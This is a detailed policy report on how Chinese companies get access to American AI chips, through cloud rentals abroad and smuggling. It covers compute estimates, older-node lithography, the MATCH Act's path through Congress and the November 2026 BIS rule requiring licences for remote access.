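The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated how China obtains chips, tools and models. Its 2026 report put cloud access under "What China Can Buy" and smuggling under "What China Must Steal". These headings separate lawful conduct from most of the unlawful conduct, although the committee admits that it uses "steal" broadly and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the practices it describes.

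The committee found that Chinese companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and use Chinese chips largely for less demanding work, such as running finished models. It cited Alibaba's training of Qwen and ByteDance's deal with Aolani as examples. It also observed that Chinese companies can send queries to advanced Western models on foreign servers, which lets them use the models as well as the chips. The committee wanted BIS to require a licence for cloud access to controlled chips, and Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

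The committee called restrictions on cloud access "non-existent". This was nearly true for commercial customers, but there were limits on military intelligence work. The committee also concluded that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign chipmaking equipment, foreign cloud access, imported memory and capabilities taken from American models. The two cloud cases, which come from press reports, show that large Chinese developers valued foreign computing, but not how their models would have performed without it.

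In a smuggling case in August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles over at least 21 shipments routed through Singapore and Malaysia. In March 2026 prosecutors announced a much larger case, accusing Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of directing a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Supermicro as a defendant, according to Fortune (2026).

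### How much of China's computing power is abroad

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents", based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including 1.03 million that they use remotely, or a little over a third.

| Source of computing power | Estimate by | H100-equivalents | Range |
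|---|---|---|---|
| Used remotely, outside China | ChinaTalk | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | ChinaTalk | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | ChinaTalk | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Smuggled | Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's analyst estimated remote use by assigning a range of possible sizes to each known project and running a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American provider Oracle. The analyst added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered projects, though the correct multiplier is unknown.

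The figure covers both rented chips and clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad. If Reuters' source was right that hundreds of thousands of chips reached subsidiaries, and many were Blackwells, those alone could make up much of the million.

Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models abroad, although ChinaTalk doubts that much of the foreign capacity is useful for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay probably matters little, since the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same cluster, and a customer in Beijing can wait for the finished model. Restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

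*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range, with a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The lower bound is based on press reports of Chinese rentals. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million. Subtracting the chips reserved for leading American AI developers left 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers reduced this to 9 million.

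The upper figure is the amount that anyone in the world could rent, so it is a ceiling on Chinese use. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, but it relies partly on the same press reports, so it only weakly confirms King's. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached a total of 2.8 million. That analyst admitted guessing a good deal and warned, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, that both totals might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

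Epoch AI's totals for Chinese ownership exclude rented foreign computing, and its smuggling estimate counts only chips that physically entered China, so neither measures Chinese companies' use of US chips abroad. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways, by scaling up known diversions to allow for undetected ones and by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The known diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for nearly 90% of that total. If either allegation proved unfounded, the estimate would need substantial revision.

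Company filings are of little help in locating the chips. Nvidia reports revenue by billing location, which may differ from where the chips go (TrendForce, 2025). Many of the companies involved publish even less. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that the largest tenant of China's data centres does not file an annual report in the US and that several of the biggest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. Published estimates of data-centre capacity inside China differ by a factor of 15, and capacity rented abroad is even harder to trace.

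Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though records can also differ because goods pass through a third country or officials classify them differently. Customs data can show hardware crossing a border but cannot detect rentals. Epoch AI's customs-based count puts about 10% of the world's AI computing power in China, but it treats a chip in Johor as Malaysian even if ByteDance uses it.

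Analysts can use satellite images of a data centre's size and cooling equipment to estimate its power use and roughly how many chips it could hold, but not to identify the customer. Leaked contracts can identify the customer, but a signed contract may never lead to a delivery. The cloud providers' billing records would be much better evidence. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their computing served companies based in China, and none would disclose it.

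## Controls on the tools that make older-node chips, 2026

The tariffs and purchasing bans of 2023 to 2025 did not stop Chinese factories from making chips. To do that, Washington would have to restrict chipmaking machines, and BIS had refused to extend its machine controls to older nodes. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the equipment controls had not changed substantively since December 2024 and that the Trump administration had considered loosening some restrictions. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed the MATCH Act, which would write tighter controls into law and keep certain machines out of China regardless of what the buyer planned to make with them.

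Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), gave two reasons for the bill. The first was that American weapons and infrastructure now widely contain Chinese older-node chips. The Commerce Department's 2024 survey had found such chips in many products, but in small numbers. The second was that Huawei and other Chinese companies were advancing quickly in AI chips, which one kind of older-node tool can also be used to make.

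### How an older-node machine makes a 7-nanometre chip

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a wafer. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and the machine shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned plate called a mask. A chemical then washes away part of the film, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers.

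A formula gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and it reaches 1.35 because water fills the space between lens and wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the factory's technique and cannot fall below 0.25. The smallest possible half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. In practice it is about 38 nanometres, so lines can repeat as closely as every 76 nanometres.

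That is enough for a 28-nanometre chip, whose closest wires are about 90 nanometres apart. On a typical 7-nanometre chip, the closest wires are about 40 nanometres apart and the transistor fins about 30.

To make such a chip, the factory builds a single layer from several exposures. For the wires, it can print every second line, 80 nanometres apart, and etch those lines into a protective layer. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres, and prints and etches the missing lines. For the fins, it can print lines 120 nanometres apart and deposit a thin film on their sides. When it removes the original lines, two thin walls remain in place of each one. Repeating these steps turns two walls into four, 30 nanometres apart. Further exposures define where to cut the walls that the circuit does not need.

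TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, using repeated exposures to print the finest wires, so the method is commercially proven. Leading manufacturers then moved to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print the same wires in one exposure. TrendForce notes that the Netherlands does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC still relies on repeated DUV exposures for its 7-nanometre chips, including AI chips for Huawei.

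A layer that needs three exposures occupies the lithography machine for three times as long as a layer that needs one, and each exposure needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and measurement. A factory with a fixed number of machines therefore finishes fewer wafers.

Repeated exposure also ruins more chips. Suppose the wires and the gaps between them are each 20 nanometres wide. If the second set of wires lands 4 nanometres off target, the gap on one side shrinks to 16 nanometres, and a larger error can join two wires. Overlay is the accuracy of this alignment, and export rules use it to separate the better immersion machines from the rest. Every additional step can also introduce defects. If repeated exposure added 30 steps and each ruined 1% of the chips, only 0.99^30, or about 74%, would survive. SMIC does not publish its yields, so the real loss is uncertain.

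### Moving machines and keeping them running

Most American equipment controls depend on what the receiving factory makes. Suppose a Chinese group sets up a new company to produce 28-nanometre car chips. The company is not on any export-control list, its plans show an older-node factory, and the supplier has no reason to doubt them. After the lithography machine arrives, the group could move it to a sister company's advanced factory. It could also leave the machine in place and have the advanced factory send wafers there to have a few layers patterned, or start making 7-nanometre chips in the original building. Some of this would break US law, but American officials cannot inspect a Chinese factory without Beijing's cooperation.

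Senator Pete Ricketts, who introduced the Senate version of the MATCH Act with Senator Andy Kim, calls the present rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies". Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* makes the same complaint about front companies and subsidiaries. Neither statement gives an example of a machine diverted this way. Diversion is an obvious risk, but the sponsors have not shown how common it is, and SMIC had years to buy immersion machines openly.

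Restrictions on servicing could affect machines already in China. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. According to ChinaTalk, the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to do this work in China's advanced factories, while the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies do it, even on machines they could no longer sell there. Some experts think all of these tools would stop working within a year without the manufacturers' help.

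ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and work for local offices or subcontractors, so a factory could hire them directly. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs a new excimer laser, the device that generates its light, usually supplied by ASML's subsidiary Cymer or by Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts. It is unclear how well such parts would maintain the overlay, or alignment between chip layers, that 7-nanometre production needs.

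A servicing ban would also make diversion harder to detect. The manufacturer's engineers know where a machine is and can often tell what kind of chip it is printing. Once they left, foreign governments would lose one of their few sources of information.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, would combine a ban on certain tools with a ban on supplying certain customers.

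The tool ban applied to all of China. It covered every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", ending the distinction between better and worse machines. It also covered cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and are mainly useful for flash memory, and any other tool that China could not make in high volume at comparable quality. Officials would have to refuse licences to sell or service these tools. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's, were exempt.

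A blanket ban on immersion lithography machines would spare exporters from checking a buyer's plans, but it would also stop a Chinese-owned factory that makes only 28-nanometre car chips from buying one. The ban would not affect all older-node production, because factories working at 65 nanometres and above generally use "dry" lithography machines, which do not use water. Many power and analogue chips are made at those sizes.

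The bill's customer ban would have gone further, affecting production of even the simplest chips at SMIC and Hua Hong, China's largest contract manufacturers of older-node chips. It covered any factory that those two companies, Huawei, or the memory makers YMTC and CXMT owned or had ever owned, as well as their affiliates and joint-venture partners. These factories could not have received anything that the United States could bring under its export rules, including foreign goods with any American content, or had such equipment serviced.

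The US government would first ask allies to adopt equivalent controls. If they had not done so within 150 days, it would have to impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule and similar powers. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking verifiable steps. The law would expire after five years.

### From the committee to the defence bill

The bill softened within three weeks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The main changes are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

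| | Introduced, 2 April | Committee substitute, April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licence applications for the listed tools | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in the listed factories | Denial | Licence required |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT |
| Minimum list of tools | Names immersion DUV, cryogenic etch and others | Refers to entries in the US control list |

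The longest possible wait rose from 240 days to 300, which would give Chinese factories more time to stockpile machines. Dropping Hua Hong mattered most for older nodes, because a Hua Hong factory that made no advanced-node chips could keep buying tools that the country-wide ban didn't cover. Immersion machines probably stayed within that ban, because the substitute cites the control-list entry for less advanced lithography machines and removes one of its technical conditions, apparently the one on overlay.

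In June Baumgartner offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to the House defence bill. It kept the 240 days but required officials to consult allies when choosing the tools and factories, and let them keep some of their reports to Congress confidential. An allied government could then tighten its controls without Washington publicly certifying that it had complied.

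The annual defence bill is an attractive way to pass other measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website, reported that the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips. But the defence bill's own passage was uncertain at the time, because Senate Democrats had just blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

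The three measures gained momentum in the autumn, when reports about Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive led lawmakers to look harder at China's access to AI chips, an issue that had little to do with lithography. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three measures. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On the morning of 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) still reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed until the next year, but the text released later that day included it.

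Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. This suggests the central mechanism survived, though his brief description does not specify which tools the ban covers or how long allies would have. If the deadline is still 240 days and the bill became law on 31 December, allies would have until 28 August 2027. As of 8 December, both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

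### Sponsors, toolmakers and governments

The sponsors mainly complain that American companies must obey stricter rules than their foreign competitors. McGuire, who endorsed the original bill, says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and the United States' third largest. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wants the next decade's growth in chip manufacturing to happen in the United States and allied countries. This industrial goal applies to older-node factories as much as to advanced ones. FDD Action instead presents DUV lithography as the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain.

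The bill would both help and hurt American toolmakers. They have already lost the business of servicing China's advanced factories, so they would gain if ASML and Tokyo Electron had to stop servicing them too. ChinaTalk puts servicing in China at up to 25% of an allied toolmaker's income, though a figure that high looks more like the share from servicing worldwide. But the country-wide ban would stop American companies from selling China some tools that they can now sell legally, a serious loss for those that depend on China as heavily as Lam Research does. The committee substitute includes a clause, meant to reassure them, that the law should not be read as requiring controls that allies do not match.

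ASML has the most to lose from the lithography ban. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. The Dutch government objects above all to American control over a Dutch company's exports. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch parliament backed the company, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). On 9 December, the same outlet's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026) described ministers and lawmakers lobbying against the bill in Washington at the last minute.

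Japan has said less publicly about the MATCH Act. When the bill first appeared, neither Japan nor the Netherlands would comment, according to Tom's Hardware. Japan has controlled 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023, but its controls are narrower than those the bill proposes.

The United States applied similar pressure in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, because the two sides have negotiated over chip tools for years and the allies' interest is commercial rather than about energy security. The United States also has more direct leverage over ASML than it had over the pipeline, because Cymer makes ASML's lasers in California.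 But the strong Dutch reaction in November suggests that ChinaTalk underestimated the diplomatic damage.

Beijing condemned the three chip bills in July. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it has over earlier measures. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing may react less sharply to controls from Congress than to controls from the president, because he could tell Chinese negotiators that the bills were not his decision.

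### Whether a ban would speed up China's own toolmaking

A ban would certainly bring Chinese toolmakers more customers. A factory manager who can buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron has good reason to, whatever Beijing's policy, because an unproven machine can lower yields for months. Without that choice, the manager would have to buy Chinese tools and help improve them.

How much this would help China depends on the tool. ChinaTalk judges Chinese machines for etching and for deposition (adding thin layers of material to the wafer) to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may be slower. Chinese companies could not quickly replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines, so a ban on foreign tools of these kinds would cause a temporary shortage, but it would then leave much of the market to them. China is much further behind in lithography, and ChinaTalk thinks losing ASML's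 machines could end advanced chipmaking there for some years.

China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, yet lithography remains its weakest field. This also counts against the strongest form of the claim, since being refused a machine is evidently not enough to make China produce its own quickly. The comparison is imperfect, because lithography machines are much harder to copy than etching machines, and China might have made even less progress if it could have bought EUV machines.

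The MATCH Act would also restrict the supply of parts to Chinese toolmakers. Both April texts treat the factories of any Chinese equipment maker as restricted sites, so companies such as NAURA and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment would lose access to American and allied components even as they gained customers. The original text judged China's ability to make a tool as of the day the law took effect, but the committee substitute dropped that date. Officials could then stop controlling some tools that China had since learned to make, so foreign companies would not have to give up sales of tools that China could already make itself.

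The ban would therefore probably speed up Chinese work on etching and deposition, where China needs the least help. In lithography, it would at first hold back production, and it could become counterproductive only if a Chinese immersion machine arrived soon.

### How far older-node chips themselves serve AI

Chips of 28 nanometres and above can do some AI work. Google made its first Tensor Processing Unit on a 28-nanometre process and began using it in its data centres in 2015. The chip was built to run finished models rather than train them. It performed up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 736. On paper, about 21 of them would match one H100, but no serious developer would train a large model on 28-nanometre chips today. Older-node chips also convert and regulate the power in every AI server.

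In 2025, Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association argued that China could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips by stacking 14-nanometre logic with 18-nanometre memory. The idea has a sound basis, because memory that sits directly on the logic can have many more connections over much shorter distances. Memory speed often matters most when running finished models, so a stacked chip could perform this task much better than its process node suggests.

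Stacking memory does less to increase calculating power. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, shows what logic of this generation can achieve. It uses a 12-nanometre process, a refinement of the 16-nanometre one, and performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,000. Matching one H100 would take about eight V100s, which would draw about 2,400 watts, compared with the H100's 700. A newer design would perform better on the same process, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. But a Chinese developer training on such chips would need many more of them, and much more electricity, than a competitor with Nvidia's latest.

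The logic and the memory in Wei's proposal both fall within the 2022 thresholds, so a Chinese factory making either already faces restrictions on American equipment. The MATCH Act as introduced would have added a country-wide ban on the tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked chips.

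## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a foreign cloud provider could fill a data centre with Nvidia's best chips and rent them all to one Chinese developer, as long as it did not know that the work was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send AI chips to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

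Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the rule's term for AI, introduced by a presidential order.) It is an "interim final rule", which means that it took effect at once but BIS may revise it after receiving public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

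### A licence for the chips, not the rental

BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's 2009 position on cloud services without fully overturning it. The licence still covers a physical chip that someone exports from the United States, sends from one foreign country to another, or transfers within a foreign country. The rule adds a new reason for requiring that licence, an end-use control that applies when the chip will be used to supply computing power to certain customers.

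Suppose a Malaysian provider orders 5,000 H100s from an American server maker and plans to rent them to a company in Shanghai. The rental contract needs no licence, but the server maker needs one to ship the chips. If BIS refuses it, the provider will not have those chips to rent out.

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. ByteDance therefore cannot avoid the rule by signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. The same test applies to companies from Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, written about the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, lists 22 countries in that group, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

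The rule applies to data centres anywhere abroad, including those where ByteDance leases capacity in Norway and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the control covers AI chips, computers that contain them, and the related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, when sold separately.

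The rule also removes a common exemption when anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. Foreign-made goods usually fall outside US export rules if American parts make up only a small share of their value. Without that exemption, an American chip remains subject to those rules after a foreign company builds it into a server.

### What the supplier has to know

The exporter needs a licence only if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" that the data centre will serve such customers above the threshold. Officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out.

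BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. They must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that data centres serving companies from the embargoed countries must identify their end users.

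The test works best when a provider builds for a known customer, as Aolani Cloud planned to do for ByteDance. A server maker that received such a large order today would have good reason to ask who would use the servers. The test is less useful when a provider buys chips first and looks for customers later, because there may be no customer yet for the supplier to identify.

### The threshold of 12,000,000

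The licence requirement applies only if the data centre gives these customers access to more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the TPP of all the chips they can use. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758

A provider can therefore rent out up to 757 H100s without a licence. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 36,000 and the limit is 333 chips.

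The threshold applies to the computing power these customers can access, regardless of the data centre's size. A site with 100,000 chips needs no licence under this control if it rents only 500 H100s to a Chinese company. Shenzhen University bought cloud time equivalent to one eight-chip server for a month, about 1% of the threshold.

The large rentals far exceed the threshold. INF Tech's Jakarta cluster has about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which are slightly faster than a standard B200 and have a TPP of about 40,000 each. The cluster's total is about 92 million, more than seven times the threshold. It would have taken five of the cluster's 32 racks to exceed the limit. ByteDance's planned installation with Aolani would be more than a hundred times the threshold.

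A developer can still do serious work below the limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3, the language model it released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). It used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At the same rate, 757 H100s would need:

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours, or about 153 days

DeepSeek had 2,048 chips and could finish in about 57 days. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run, so a developer starting from scratch would need longer than 153 days. Even so, a Chinese company could train a model of V3's size in about five months on chips that need no licence under this control. A run ten times as large would take more than four years, by which time the model would be obsolete. The threshold therefore stops a company from using a single rented cluster to train the largest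 models, but still lets it train smaller ones, adapt existing ones or run finished ones for customers.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not the total over time. Under Heim and Egan's 2023 proposal, checks would instead begin once a customer had used a certain number of operations. Their method follows the size of the training run more closely, but the provider must keep a running count. Under the BIS rule, a provider can work out in advance whether a contract needs a licence.

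The limit is low by the standards of earlier rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let suppliers send an eligible buyer chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million each year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold. But that exception was meant for buyers outside the embargoed countries, while the new limit concerns companies that the US government does not want supplied with advanced chips at all.

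Computing power at "linked data centers" is added together, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by spreading a cluster over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a provider rented a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 more at a linked site in Indonesia, the total TPP would be about 15.8 million, which is over the limit. If the sites were not linked, each would be counted separately at about 7.9 million, which is below the limit.

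It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in one of these countries, while Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies" headquartered there. If each customer has its own limit, a provider could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies, but if they share one limit, a second such rental would exceed it. The firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power key issues for public comment, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

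### Changes after delivery

BIS also applies the rule to changes of use after shipment. Otherwise, a provider could avoid it by importing chips for local customers and signing a Chinese customer a month later. If a data centre abroad begins to supply such customers above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence.

The legal basis is that the EAR can treat a change in a chip's end use or end user as a transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies whether or not the company holding the chip took part in the original sale, so buying a chip second-hand does not avoid it. This nearly removes the distinction between licensing chips and licensing rentals, because a Malaysian provider that already owns its chips needs an American agency's permission to carry out a large contract with a Chinese customer.

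Providers that were already supplying these customers before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough. BIS's regulations generally allow it 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so even a provider that applied on the first day might not have an answer in time.

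A provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would cut off its supply of new chips. That is a serious threat to a company like Nscale, which is still expanding, but would matter less to a provider that already has all the chips it needs, at least until those chips become outdated. Companies with chips already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

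The rule may also affect how BIS treats rentals from before November. Morrison Foerster says it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes the older requirement as applying to chips "destined for" companies headquartered in the embargoed countries. Lawyers had generally taken this to mean companies that acquire the chips. If BIS reads it to include chips that a provider bought to serve a Chinese customer, suppliers could face penalties for some rentals that seemed legal at the time.

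### Recommender systems and case-by-case review

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show each user. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters most to companies such as ByteDance, which might otherwise need a licence to keep their recommendation-based apps running abroad.

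EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the exemption covers only access used exclusively for this purpose and comes with reporting requirements. The same chips can also train a language model. If ByteDance used a cluster to recommend videos during the day and to train a chatbot at night, the cluster would no longer qualify. Detecting such mixed use is one of several problems with enforcing the rule.

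For everything else above the threshold, BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register still applies to chips for a Chinese company's own facilities abroad. For example, BIS would presume denial if Alibaba wanted to buy 5,000 H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but would review the application case by case if a Malaysian company wanted to buy them and rent them to Alibaba.

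The difference is larger still for Blackwell chips, which BIS will not license for sale to China. Under the new rule, BIS could still grant a licence for a foreign data centre that rents Blackwells to a Chinese company. It could refuse every such application and make the rule almost a ban, or approve most of them and make it a register of large customers. Case-by-case review also lets the administration tighten or relax its policy during trade talks without issuing a new rule, as it did with the H20.

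### The five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

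Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter files reports on the sales. This gives Microsoft or Oracle an advantage over a local competitor in Malaysia, which now has to wait for a licence. But an American provider in Malaysia would still need a licence to bring in chips for a Chinese customer above the threshold.

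The two requirements combine as follows:

| Chips going to | Large Chinese customer? | Country licence | Remote-access licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider in Malaysia | No | No, but exporter reports | No |
| American provider in Malaysia | Yes | No, but exporter reports | Yes |
| Malaysian provider in Malaysia | No | Yes | No |
| British provider in Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese provider in Australia | Yes | No | Yes |

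The country requirement addresses smuggling more than renting. The remote-access control does not cover a chip that a Malaysian provider uses for Malaysian customers, but that chip could still be smuggled. The licence requirement lets BIS examine the buyer before the chip is exported.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Washington may restrict imports from their countries, require new licences for their chips or lower their standing in the export control system. It may also put companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List. Import restrictions would affect industries that have nothing to do with computing.

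### Foundries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies that cannot rent Nvidia chips might instead design their own and have them made abroad. A January 2025 rule on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, already dealt with part of this risk. Under the rule, foundries and packaging companies had to presume that certain advanced-node logic chips were restricted AI chips for data centres, unless the designer was on an approved or authorised list or other evidence showed that the chip was something else. One way to overcome the presumption was for a trusted packaging company to confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

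The November rule removes some of these options for designers that are not approved or authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. BIS says the change affects designers in places where AI chips need a licence. A foundry will therefore find it harder to treat such a designer's order as one for an ordinary phone or networking chip, even if it is one. The change could delay legitimate products, but without it a Chinese company could use a design office in a third country to get chips it could not buy from Nvidia.

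BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after promising to do so. This removed most of that rule's provisions, including the control on the weights of trained models. The new rule can restrict the chips that a Chinese customer uses to train a model, but American export rules no longer specifically control the resulting model. BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for AI chips going to three of its country groups, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Without that reach, chips made by TSMC in Taiwan might escape the new controls.

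### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also cited the act as its reason for skipping the usual advance notice and public comment. The act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review, so a provider challenging the rule would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

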